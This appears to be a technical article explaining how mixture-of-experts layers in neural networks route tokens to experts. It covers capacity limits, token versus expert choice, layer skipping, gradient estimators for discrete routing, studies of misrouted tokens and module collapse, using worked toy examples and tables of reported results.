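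In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) run a single expert but multiply its output by its softmax weight over all the experts. The toy layer would then output 0.644 × 4, or about 2.58. The weighting stays soft even though only one expert runs, which allows training to adjust the router.

### Expert capacity and dropped tokens

Large models process many tokens at once, with different experts on different processors. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other processors sit idle while the busy ones finish. Google's TPU chips also require the size of every array to be fixed in advance. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets a capacity, the largest number of tokens an expert processes from one group of tokens.

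The table gives made-up routing weights for six tokens and three experts. The last two columns show the two main ways of using these weights to select experts.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Best expert for each token | Best two tokens for each expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| old | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2 | none |
| clock | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
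| stopped | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| at | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| noon | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |

Picking along the rows is called token choice, and picking down the columns is called expert choice. Both names are figurative, since the router selects in either case.

GShard uses token choice with two experts per token, so its capacity here would be 2 × 6 ÷ 3, or four tokens per expert. It first goes through the tokens in order and assigns each to its best expert if there is room, which fills expert 2 with four tokens. It then goes through the tokens again to assign the second-best experts. It rescales each token's top two weights to sum to one and, to save capacity, uses the second expert with a probability of twice its rescaled weight. For "stopped", the rescaled weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so expert 1 also processes it 80% of the time. For "clock", the second weight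 is 0.16, so the probability is 32%. Expert 2 is the second-best expert for "The" and "noon" but has no room left, so those tokens get only one expert each.

If neither of a token's experts has room, the program drops the token. Its representation still reaches the next layer unchanged through the transformer's residual connection, which adds each block's input to its output.

Fedus and colleagues turned capacity into an adjustable setting:

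capacity = (tokens ÷ experts) × capacity factor

With one expert per token and a capacity factor of 1, each expert in the table has room for two tokens. Expert 2 drops two of its four tokens, while experts 1 and 3 each have an empty place. With a factor of 2, the program drops no tokens but reserves 12 places for six tokens, leaving half of them empty.

Which tokens are dropped depends on the implementation. Many implementations favour earlier tokens, which here would keep "old" and "clock". Batch priority routing goes through the tokens in order of their highest weight, starting with the largest, which would keep "clock" and "at". Puigcerver and colleagues found that this significantly improves results, especially with one expert per token.

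Fedus and colleagues compared top-1 and top-2 routing in models with 128 experts per layer. After 100,000 steps, top-2 had slightly lower log perplexity with a capacity factor of 2 (1.547 against 1.554), but top-1 had the lower value with a factor of 1 (1.561 against 1.572). Top-1 was also faster, and its best setting reached a fixed quality target in 62.8 hours, against 68.7 for the best top-2 setting. The small gain from a second expert at the higher capacity factor did not make up for the extra training time.

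They also report that their models typically dropped under 1% of tokens, helped by an added penalty for uneven loads. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with token choice, some experts received 20% to 40% more tokens than they had room for. The two figures need not conflict, since the first is a share of all tokens and the second describes the most overloaded experts.

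### Picking tokens for each expert

Zhou and colleagues removed the overload by selecting tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. The router computes the same table of weights, but the program goes down each expert's column and picks the k tokens with the highest weights. They set k in advance to n × c ÷ e, for n tokens, e experts and a capacity factor c. With six tokens, three experts and c = 1, every expert receives exactly two tokens, so none has an empty place or overflows.

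The last column of the table shows the drawback. Expert 2 takes "clock" and "at", experts 1 and 3 both take "stopped", and no expert takes "old", even though its weight of 0.55 for expert 2 is higher than any weight "stopped" has. Zhou and colleagues put experts in only every other layer, so a token that no expert takes still goes through an ordinary feed-forward block in the next layer.

The expert choice models used a capacity factor of 2, so each token had two experts on average, as in GShard. In one model, most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% to three or four, and about 3% to more than four. A version limited to two experts per token averaged 83.2 on 11 language tasks, compared with 84.0 without the limit. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving certain tokens more computation than others. In a larger model with 143 billion parameters, expert choice averaged 92.6 on the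 same tasks, compared with 90.3 for GShard's top-2 routing and 88.9 for Switch's top-1 routing. Expert choice also needed less than half as many training steps as top-2 routing to reach the same perplexity.

Most language models still do not use expert choice routing because, like SMEAR, it leaks information from later tokens. Expert 2 skipped "old" only because "clock" and "at", which come later, had higher weights. When the model writes a new sentence, those words do not exist yet, so it cannot apply the routing rule it trained with. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting many texts and putting the tokens of each text into separate groups, so that a token competes only with tokens from other texts.

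Token choice avoids the problem only while no expert is full. In the GShard example, later words took the place of "The" in its second expert.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that token choice prevails because it suits writing one token at a time, not because it is the best rule for training. Diffusion language models offer a test of this. They start from a text that is all blanks and fill it in over several passes, with the whole text in view each time, so there is no leak. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained such models with both rules. Expert choice reached the same training loss in 10.6 hours, against 20.7 for token choice.

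Most of that gain came from using the hardware more fully. Each processor did about 52 trillion operations a second with expert choice and between 25 and 35 trillion with token choice, depending on the capacity limit. Token choice was slowest with no limit, because every processor had to wait for the busiest one.

### Routing tokens, texts or tasks

Most large language models route every token separately. One advantage is that this spreads the load more evenly across experts. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each, and the router picks four of 256 experts. If it picks once per text, each expert gets about 16 texts, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 25%. If it picks once per token, each expert gets about 7,800 tokens, and the variation is about 1%. Nearby tokens often go to the same experts, so the real difference is smaller.

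Token routing can also give better predictions, as it did for Expert Choice in the tests of Lory.

Token routing also has drawbacks. Ruder and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues (2021), who found that such models send words with similar grammar or meaning to the same experts, but not similar phrases or sentences. Because the experts must also share the load evenly, the router cannot keep sending a long, repetitive text to the one expert that suits it best, and several experts may have to learn the same thing. Ruder and colleagues also cite Artetxe and colleagues (2022), who found that models with token routing did worse on text from outside their training domains.

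Routing a whole text at once makes the choice less sensitive to individual words, and the computer needs to load only the experts for that text. But the same experts then have to handle everything in it, including a quotation in another language or a block of code. Kudugunta and colleagues (2021) tried two such schemes for machine translation. One routed each sentence on the average of its token representations, and the other routed on a learned representation of the task. Task labels make routing more stable, according to Ruder and colleagues, but someone has to supply them, or a separate classifier has to guess the task.

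Labels on the input can also replace the learned router. Fan and colleagues (2021) gave each family of languages its own expert in a translation model, and Gururangan and colleagues (2022) chose modules by the source of the text. An intermediate design gives each document a small pool of experts and routes its tokens within the pool.

### Varying the number of experts

GShard runs two experts for every token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a difficult sum. Top-p routing, which *Mixture of Predefined Experts* (2026) lists among the common strategies, instead adds experts from highest weight to lowest until their total weight reaches a chosen minimum. The weights in the toy layer are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, so a minimum of 0.6 requires one expert, 0.8 requires two and 0.9 requires three. If the weights were all 0.25, a minimum of 0.8 would require all four. Top-p routing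 therefore tends to run more experts when the router's weights are more even.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for varying k, the number of experts selected. With a fixed k, training can produce redundant experts, and in the setting the paper analyses, an adaptive k keeps inputs away from experts that do not match them. Another option is to add "zero experts", which output nothing and need no computation, so a token assigned to one runs fewer real experts. According to the 2026 survey, all such schemes need limits on both average and worst-case computation.

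The share of modules that run is hard to control, as an early example shows. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* divides each layer into blocks of units and decides separately whether to run each block. A small function computes a probability for each block from the activity of the previous layer, and the block runs with that probability. Extra penalties in training push the share of active blocks towards a target. The best model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, had a target of one block in sixteen (about 6%) but ran 18% of its blocks on average.

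The savings were still large. In the paper's tests, one of the networks had a 49.7% error rate and took 2.0 seconds to process the test images on a single processor core, while an ordinary network with the same error rate took 8.3 seconds. A version that picked blocks at random ran at nearly the same speed but had a 62.9% error rate, so choosing blocks based on the input reduced errors.

Many recent models instead fix part of the selection by running a shared expert on every token, whatever the router's scores. The layer adds the shared expert's output to the weighted outputs of the selected experts. A.X K2 has one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer. Some knowledge, such as common grammar, is useful for almost every token, and without a shared expert many of the routed experts might each have to learn it. A shared expert also ensures that the layer does some processing on every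 token, even if the routed experts have no room for it.

### Skipping layers and stopping early

The router can also choose how many layers a token goes through. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), the router gives every token a single score at each routed transformer block. The tokens with the highest scores go through the block's attention and feed-forward layers, and the others skip the block unchanged. For a selected token with representation x and score r, the output is x + r·f(x), where f is the block's computation.

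Fixing the number of selected tokens in advance also fixes the total computation. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so selecting half of them cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter. The best setting sent only 256 of 2,048 tokens through every second block and all of them through the other blocks, so the average token went through about 56% of the blocks.

Given the same training computation, these models were up to 1.5% better on the training objective than the best ordinary transformers. Others matched the ordinary models with as little as half the computation per pass. Models that skipped tokens at random did far worse.

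Tokens tended to go through more blocks where the model was less certain of the next word, which fits the idea that harder predictions get more computation. Difficulty is probably not the only factor, though. When a token skips a block, later tokens can't attend to it in that block, so a token may also go through a block because it helps predict later words.

Selecting the highest-scoring tokens in a text is a form of expert choice and has the same leak, because whether a token is selected depends on later tokens. Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds a training penalty that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a fixed threshold and the others below it, so that when the model writes, the program can compare each score with the threshold without seeing later tokens. This made the model's predictions 0.2% to 0.3% worse. The other trains a small separate network to predict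 whether a token would be selected, without changing the model's own training objective. Its predictions were over 97% accurate soon after training began, and switching to it reduced performance only slightly.

They also combined layer skipping with ordinary experts. Adding an expert that does nothing worked distinctly better than lowering the capacity of the real experts and dropping the surplus tokens. They suggest that the do-nothing expert lets the model learn which tokens can skip processing, whereas the router had matched the dropped tokens to an expert.

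In early exit, an older scheme, a token that stops skips all the remaining layers. In Mixture-of-Depths, a token can skip the middle layers and take part again later. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies early exit to a model that reuses the same block of layers up to three times. All tokens go through the block once, two thirds go through it at least twice, and one third go through it three times.

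They trained the models with equal computation and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 20 billion | 42.3% |
| Three passes for every token | 118 million | 20 billion | 41.5% |
| One to three passes, expert choice | 118 million | 30 billion | 42.6% |
| One to three passes, token choice | 118 million | 30 billion | 40.0% |

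Expert choice beat three fixed passes partly because the computation it saved was used to train on more text. When trained on 20 billion tokens, the expert-choice model scored 41.8% and used a third less computation than the ordinary transformer. Token choice, which sets the number of passes for each token at the start, did worse than giving every token three passes. Even with a balancing penalty, it often failed to spread the tokens evenly over the three depths.

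In an example from Bae and colleagues, words rich in content, such as "Drugs", get three passes, "and" and a line break get two, and words of moderate importance usually get one. The example only partly supports their conclusion that more important words get more passes.

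## Training a router through a discrete choice

Top-k routing runs the k experts with the highest scores, and a small change in the scores usually leaves that set the same. In the toy layer, top-1 routing runs expert 1 until expert 2's score passes 2. Backpropagation relies on derivatives, which measure the effect of tiny changes. The derivative of this choice is zero everywhere except at the tie, where it does not exist, so backpropagation through the choice gives no signal about whether a different expert would have done better.

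SMEAR avoids differentiating through a discrete choice by merging all the experts into one. Methods that keep the experts separate and run only a few have to ignore part of the derivative or estimate it.

### What standard training leaves out

Write zᵢ for the choice (1 if expert i runs, 0 if not), pᵢ for its softmax weight over all the experts and fᵢ for its output. The layer computes y = Σᵢ zᵢ pᵢ fᵢ, and the effect of score sⱼ on the output has two parts:

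∂y/∂sⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢ fᵢ ∂pᵢ/∂sⱼ + Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂sⱼ

The first sum is the weighting term, which covers how much the chosen experts count, and the second is the selection term, which covers which experts run. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) make this split in *ProbMoE* and point out that standard training drops the selection term. *GRIN* (2024) describes the same practice as treating the top-k choice as a constant.

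How much the router can learn from the weighting term depends on how the layer sets its weights. If the toy layer uses top-1 routing and rescales the chosen weight to one, the weight is p₁/p₁, which is 1 whatever the scores are, so the router gets no gradient. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* when they built a router for LoRA adapters, small add-on modules for an existing language model. Each adapter had learned its task at full strength, so multiplying it by a softmax weight would weaken it, but rescaling the weight to one would leave the router with no gradient.

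The Switch Transformer keeps the full softmax weight instead, which gives the toy layer an output of 2.58. All four scores now affect the output, which rises at a rate of 0.92 as expert 1's score rises and falls at rates of 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08 as the scores of experts 2, 3 and 4 rise. But expert 1's is the only expert output used to calculate these figures. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and expert 2 would output exactly 10 if it ran. Training still raises expert 1's score and lowers expert 2's, because the layer's output of 2.58 is too low.

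A formula in Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, covers routing with two or more experts and rescaled weights gⱼ. It gives a rate of gⱼ(fⱼ − y) for an expert that runs and zero for one that does not. Under top-2 routing, the toy layer's rates are 0.59 for expert 1, −0.59 for expert 2 and zero for the other two. Training can compare experts 1 and 2 because both ran. It can also lower a poor expert's score until that expert drops out of the set, but the gradient contains no information about how well the replacement will do. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts*, call this gradient blocking.

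### Estimating the missing part

The choice becomes differentiable, on average, if the router makes it at random. Let the router draw one expert with probabilities pᵢ, and let Lᵢ be the error when expert i runs alone. The expected error is J = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ, the same quantity as E₂ in the 1991 design, and its derivative is

∂J/∂sⱼ = pⱼ (Lⱼ − J)

Training raises the score of any expert whose error is below average. Calculating this update exactly requires running every expert, which hard selection is meant to avoid. Researchers therefore estimate the update and judge the estimates by their bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over many draws, and their variance, which measures how widely single estimates scatter around their average.

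REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, needs only the expert that the router drew. If that is expert i, the estimate is

Lᵢ ∂log pᵢ/∂sⱼ = Lᵢ (1 − pⱼ) if j = i, and −Lᵢ pⱼ if not

The estimate is unbiased, because its average over draws equals the exact derivative, but its variance is high. If the correct answer in the toy layer is 1, the exact derivative for expert 1's score is 1.82. The estimate is 3.20 when the router draws expert 1, 0 for expert 2, −0.64 for expert 3 and −5.80 for expert 4. Its standard deviation is 2.10, which is larger than the derivative itself. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average error so far, from the error keeps the estimate unbiased. With J as the baseline, the standard deviation here falls to 1.47.

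The straight-through estimator, from the 2013 paper by Bengio, Léonard and Courville, uses the hard choice to compute the output and the softmax weights to compute the gradient. In code, the weight is

wᵢ = pᵢ + stop(zᵢ − pᵢ)

where stop() marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The two pᵢ cancel when the program computes the output, leaving zᵢ, but only the first one contributes to the gradient. The table compares the methods for a correct answer of 1, with expert 1 running in both approximate methods. "Up" and "down" show the direction in which training moves each score.

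| Expert | Output | Squared error if it runs alone | Exact | REINFORCE | Straight-through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | down 1.82 | down 3.20 | down 4.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | up 1.46 | up 2.13 | up 2.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | up 0.45 | up 0.78 | up 1.44 |
| 4 | −2 | 9 | down 0.09 | up 0.29 | up 0.91 |

Both approximations raise expert 4's score, which should go down. With REINFORCE, this is chance in a single draw, and the average over many draws is correct. With straight-through, it is bias, because the average over draws still raises the score by 0.53. Straight-through uses the slope of the error at 4, the output the layer produced. A lower output is better there, so the estimator favors expert 4, which has the lowest output, although −2 is as far from the correct answer as 4 is. The full straight-through estimator needs the outputs of all four experts, so it saves no computation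 in training.

Gumbel-softmax, which two groups proposed in 2016, makes the draw itself smooth. It adds random noise Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to each score, where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and then applies a softmax:

wᵢ = exp((sᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Choosing the expert with the highest noisy score is exactly equivalent to drawing one at random from the softmax probabilities. The temperature τ sets how close the weights come to a hard choice. Without noise, expert 1's weight in the toy layer is 0.644 at a temperature of 1, 0.865 at 0.5 and almost 1 at 0.1. A high temperature gives steady gradients, but they are biased because they are computed for a blend of experts that the finished model will not use. A low temperature reduces this bias but increases the variance of the gradients.

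Other methods replace the top-k rule with a continuous function. Kada and colleagues include DSelect-k and ReMoE (described below) in this group. They note that these methods smooth the gating function while experts still switch on and off.

Rosenbaum and colleagues measured the bias and variance of gradient estimates in a setting small enough to calculate the exact gradient. They gave each option a random reward between 0 and 1, assigned the options random probabilities and compared sampled gradients with the exact one, using 22 sets of rewards and 22 sets of probabilities for each number of options. Gumbel-softmax had much lower variance than REINFORCE, but its bias gave it a larger mean squared error. RELAX, which reduces REINFORCE's variance with a correction learned by a small neural network, had very low variance when there were many options, but an even larger error than Gumbel-softmax.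 Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that the network had too little training.

The comparison did not predict much about real routing. When routers were trained on images and sentences with task labels, Gumbel-softmax and RELAX performed about as well as REINFORCE-type methods, and reinforcement-learning methods that estimate the value of each option did better than all of them. The paper attributes this to exploration. Methods that sample from the router's probabilities often try a second module that is nearly as good as the first, and each try changes that module's parameters in ways that can interfere with its other uses.

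### Estimators for large models

A large model is hard to train with either the noise of REINFORCE or the full computation that straight-through requires. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a compromise that takes little computation. The layer uses rescaled top-k weights for its output and the full softmax weights for the gradient, but sums the gradient only over the experts that ran. In the toy layer with top-1 routing, the output would stay at 4 and the rates would be 0.92, −0.61, −0.22 and −0.08, the same as for the Switch Transformer. The router's gradient is no longer zero, and every score changes on every token, although the experts that did not run still contribute nothing to the calculation.

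SparseMixer, an earlier estimator, shows how a better gradient for the router can harm the experts. According to *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023), its more accurate version requires the layer to halve the selected expert's output during training but not afterwards, and this mismatch made the experts much harder to train. SparseMixer therefore halves the output only when the router has drawn an expert other than its top-scoring one. *GRIN* uses a successor to SparseMixer.

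Yao, Cui and colleagues (2025) run every expert during training, but only while adapting an existing model to new tasks. Their method, *DenseMixer*, uses the inactive experts' outputs only for the router's gradient, and the finished model still uses ordinary top-k routing. They report better results than standard training on models of 7, 14 and 30 billion parameters. For a layer that picks 4 of 60 experts, the method requires 15 times as many expert runs. Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the extra runs by substituting a running average of each inactive expert's past outputs. This takes little computation, but the average is the same for every token, so it cannot show that an expert would suit a particular token unusually well.

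Zhao and colleagues' ProbMoE returns to random draws, but draws whole sets of experts. Each expert has a selection probability, the sigmoid of its score. The router draws one set of exactly k experts, and a set's chance of being drawn is proportional to the product of its members' selection probabilities and the other experts' probabilities of being left out. With top-2 routing, the toy layer would draw experts 1 and 2 together 59% of the time, experts 1 and 3 together 22% of the time, and one of the other four pairs the rest of the time. An expert's overall chance mⱼ of running is the sum of the probabilities of the sets that contain it. This gives 0.88, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.12 for the four experts.

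Listing every set would be impossible with 60 experts, but a table of running totals gives the same chances in about N × k steps for N experts. The layer's weights are

wⱼ = (mⱼ + stop(zⱼ − mⱼ)) pⱼ

This is a straight-through estimator that uses each expert's probability of running in place of its softmax weight. The router also gets the ordinary weighting gradient through pⱼ. Only the experts in the drawn set run. Sampling occasionally draws an unlikely expert, which gives the router a training signal about it. After training, the model picks the most probable set.

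Zhao and colleagues presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They compared methods on several tasks by fine-tuning two existing models, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and picks 8 of 64 experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 14.3 billion and picks 4 of 60. The "frozen" column shows the results when the router stayed fixed during fine-tuning. Higher scores are better.

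| Model and task | Frozen router | Standard training | DenseMixer | ProbMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE, school maths | 44.9 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| OLMoE, law | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| OLMoE, translation | 28.3 | 27.6 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| OLMoE, summaries | 36.1 | 33.7 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| OLMoE, code | 17.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 22.8 |
| Qwen, school maths | 53.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
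| Qwen, law | 33.0 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen, translation | 32.8 | 30.0 | 33.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen, summaries | 38.3 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen, code | 35.2 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 35.0 |

Standard router training helped little, and in six of the ten rows leaving the router unchanged worked at least as well. ProbMoE has the highest score in seven rows, but six of those are for law, translation and summarization, where each test set has only 100 items and another language model graded the answers. On the maths test, which has 1,319 items, ProbMoE leads by three points on OLMoE but trails DenseMixer on Qwen. ProbMoE also sometimes needed more passes through the training data than the other methods.

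Zhao and colleagues compared estimated gradients with the exact gradient in a synthetic test with 10 experts and 252 possible sets of five, using the angle between them to measure distance. ProbMoE had a bias of 0.070 and a variance of 0.008, compared with 0.105 and 0.020 for DenseMixer, but the results varied enough across runs to overlap. In an ablation on OLMoE's maths task, random draws scored 50.2 with ProbMoE's gradient and 46.6 with a DenseMixer-style gradient, so the draws alone do not explain the gain. Another version, which lets the number of experts vary from token to token, used about 80% as many experts on the same task and scored 1.8 points lower.

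### Smoothing the selection rule

*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces the top-k rule and the softmax with a single ReLU, so each expert's weight is its score if positive and zero otherwise. The toy layer's weights would be 2, 1, 0 and 0, and experts 1 and 2 would run. An expert's weight shrinks to zero before the expert stops running, so the output no longer jumps. The number of active experts now depends on the scores, and Wang and colleagues add a way to control it during training.

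ReMoE's developers report better results than top-k routing across model sizes and numbers of experts. The gradient through the ReLU is still zero for any expert with a negative score, so the prediction error gives no signal about experts that did not run. In the tests on Qwen, ReMoE scored 46.3 on maths and 17.0 on translation, well below standard training. Those tests converted a finished top-k model, whereas ReMoE is designed for training from scratch, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it works when used as intended.

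Zasada, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMoE*, also at ICML, use the smoothed top-k rule called LapSum. Their method, which is unrelated to the 2023 Soft MoE, finds a threshold x such that

Σᵢ F(sᵢ − x) = k

where F is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, the cumulative distribution of a Laplace distribution. Each expert's weight is F(sᵢ − x), so the weights sum to k instead of one. For k = 2, the toy layer's threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 0.89, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.11. To save computation, SoftMoE then sets all weights below a cut-off to zero. With a cut-off of 0.25, three experts would run.

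The cut-off brings back the jump and the zero gradient. Zasada and colleagues acknowledge that SoftMoE is therefore not a differentiable replacement for hard top-k selection. It does add a gradient with respect to k, so training can learn how many experts each layer should run, on average, within a fixed total for the network. In their 10-layer models, the last three layers used about half the total.

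The SoftMoE experiments used models with 32 experts per layer, trained on two collections of web text, and measured prediction loss, where lower is better. On the larger collection, ordinary top-2 routing reached 2.24, and SoftMoE without learned budgets reached 2.23 with an average of 1.81 experts. With learned budgets it reached 2.22 with 2.19 experts, the same loss as top-3 routing. On the smaller collection, one version without learned budgets reached 2.70 with 3.73 experts, against 2.75 for top-4. The gains are modest, in models of 1.6 billion parameters, and may come from varying the number of experts per token instead of from a better signal about which experts to pick.

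Kada and colleagues keep the selection rule but give the router a second source of guidance. They attach a small extra router to an already trained dense image classifier, train it only to make confident and evenly spread assignments, and then train the real router to imitate it. On ImageNet with one expert per token, accuracy rose from 77.85% to 78.78% in their smallest model and from 82.63% to 83.34% in the next size up. The extra router has no information about which expert gives the better answer, so some of the harm from standard training may come from unstable routing that keeps changing each expert's inputs, and not only from picking the wrong expert.

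### How good are the routes that training finds?

If standard training never evaluates the experts it does not run, a finished router may be missing better choices. Yoon and colleagues tested this in four finished language models, without changing any parameters. They collected each model's own solutions to hard maths problems, mainly 100 from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and used those that reached the correct answer. At each token, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts in the model's last mixture-of-experts layer and generated 32 alternative routes, each time adding Gumbel noise to the scores and picking the top k. Each alternative ran as many experts as the model's own route, so it needed the same computation. They then ran the rest of the model with each route and recorded the probability of the next token in the solution.

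Yoon and colleagues sorted the tokens by their average probability over the 32 alternatives. In Qwen3-30B, which picks 8 of 128 experts, 79% of tokens averaged above 90%. The choice of route hardly mattered for these tokens, as the model's own route gave 99.6% and the best route 99.8%. On the 7% of tokens that averaged 50% or less, which they call fragile, the model's own route gave 40.2% and the best route 60.6%. The other three models showed the same pattern.

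| Model | Fragile tokens | Probability, model's own route | Probability, best route | How often the model's own route was best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| OLMoE | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 6.4% |

Picking one of the 33 routes at random would find the best one 3% of the time, so three of the four routers did worse than chance on this measure. In Qwen3-30B, the gap on fragile tokens was 11.4 points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. The gap was 19 to 21 points on two sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

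Picking the best of the 32 routes requires knowing the next token, so some gap would appear even if no router could have predicted which route would win. If the correct token's probability were normally distributed across routes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would on average be about 21 points above the mean. The 20-point gap therefore shows that the choice of route has a large effect on hard tokens, but not how much of that effect a router could learn to exploit. The model's own route rarely ranks first, but this is also weak evidence. The alternatives are random variations on that route, which may put it near the middle of the range and so make it rarely the best or the worst.

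The model's own route gave about the same probability as the average alternative at every level of difficulty. On hard tokens, the router's first choice was little better than a noisy version of that choice.

Yoon and colleagues note two further limitations. They changed one layer at a time, so they do not know whether the gaps in different layers add up or cancel out. They also used only correct solutions. Some tokens in those solutions may have been chosen by luck, and a low probability for such a token is not a fault in the router.

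One experiment tested whether a router could learn better choices by retraining only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the parameters. For each token with a high error, the training procedure sampled alternative routes. If the best of these had a lower error than the current route, the router was trained to prefer it, with more weight given to larger improvements. The training data came from about 2,200 correct solutions per model, and the retrained models used ordinary top-k routing.

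Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each, and measured the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The retrained models did better at most values of K, and at some of them the 95% confidence bands did not overlap. The paper presents these small gains as evidence that better routes are reachable, not as a method for improving models. The bands reflect the randomness of the attempts but not the choice of problems, 60 of which came from one competition and 30 from another, so results on other problems could differ by more than the bands suggest.

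The routing measurements after retraining are also mixed. On the original model's solutions, the new router found the best route for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability of the correct token on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap to the best route grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. When the retrained model wrote its own solutions, the probability was 39.0% and a smaller share of tokens was fragile. The router can evidently close some of the gap, but this update left most of it in place. Yoon and colleagues suggest comparing routes during the original training by running a few alternatives and adding their errors to the objective. They leave open whether that is feasible at full scale. Balancing losses do not make this comparison, since they depend on how many tokens each expert gets rather than how well another expert would have done.

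### Ties between experts

The selection term is zero for almost every individual input, but its effect on the average error is not. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a router sends those below a boundary c to expert 1 and the rest to expert 2. Moving the boundary up by a small distance d switches the inputs just above c to expert 1, and the average error changes by about

d × (L₁(c) − L₂(c))

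where L₁(c) and L₂(c) are the two experts' errors at the boundary. The whole effect comes from inputs where the router's scores are tied. A batch of training examples almost never contains one exactly at the tie, and for one close to it, top-1 routing runs only one of the two experts that need comparing.

Soft selection spreads this signal over a band of inputs around the tie, where both experts have substantial weight. Lowering the temperature narrows the band and brings the soft router closer to the hard one. Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, bounds the remaining difference using the margin Δ between an input's two highest scores. With K experts and temperature τ, the experts other than the top one have a combined weight of at most (K − 1) exp(−Δ/τ). With two experts and a temperature of 0.1, a margin of 1 leaves the lower-scoring expert with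 a weight of about 0.00005, while a margin of 0.01 leaves it with 0.475 and the top expert with 0.525.

The difference between the soft and hard routers therefore depends on how many inputs have small margins. Rastegar proves that if the share of inputs with a margin of t or less is at most C × tᵅ, for some constants C and α and every router under consideration, the two routers' average errors differ by at most a constant times τᵅ, where τ is the temperature. The proof assumes squared error and bounded answers and outputs. When inputs are spread smoothly across the boundaries and the router's scores change at a steady rate there, α is 1, so halving the temperature halves the bound. The theorem also implies that, for a suitably bounded set of parameters, the best soft solutions approach the best hard ones as the temperature falls, but it does not show that training will find them.

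Lowering the temperature does not help when experts are exactly tied. Suppose that for a tenth of the inputs, the router gives two experts the same score and all the others far lower scores. The two experts output 4 and 1, and the correct answer is 4. At any low temperature, the soft router outputs 2.5 for these inputs, with a squared error of 2.25. The hard router outputs 4 or 1, depending on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, so its squared error is 0 or 9.

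## Module collapse and load balancing

In Eigen and colleagues' mixture of experts, the experts that took an early lead trained more, were given more weight and came to dominate the others. Hard selection strengthens this feedback loop, because a module that does not run gets no corrections. Researchers call it module collapse when nearly every input ends up going to one or a few modules.

### How a small lead grows

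Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate collapse with data points that lie along two straight lines. In a numerical version of their example, half the points lie on y = 2x and half on y = −x, and the router's input identifies each point's line. Each of three modules multiplies x by one adjustable slope. The table gives the modules' squared errors at x = 1 before training.

| Module | Starting slope | Error on y = 2x | Error on y = −x |
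| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | −5 | 49 | 16 |

Module 1 is the best choice for both lines, so the router sends it every point. Training on both lines moves its slope to 0.5, halfway between 2 and −1, where its error is 2.25 on each line. The other modules still have errors of at least 9. If module 2 had trained on only the first line and module 3 on only the second, both errors would have fallen to zero, but the router would have had to keep choosing modules that do worse at first. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe collapse as a local optimum that comes from maximising early transfer, because when every module is bad, training one of them on all the data brings the quickest improvement.

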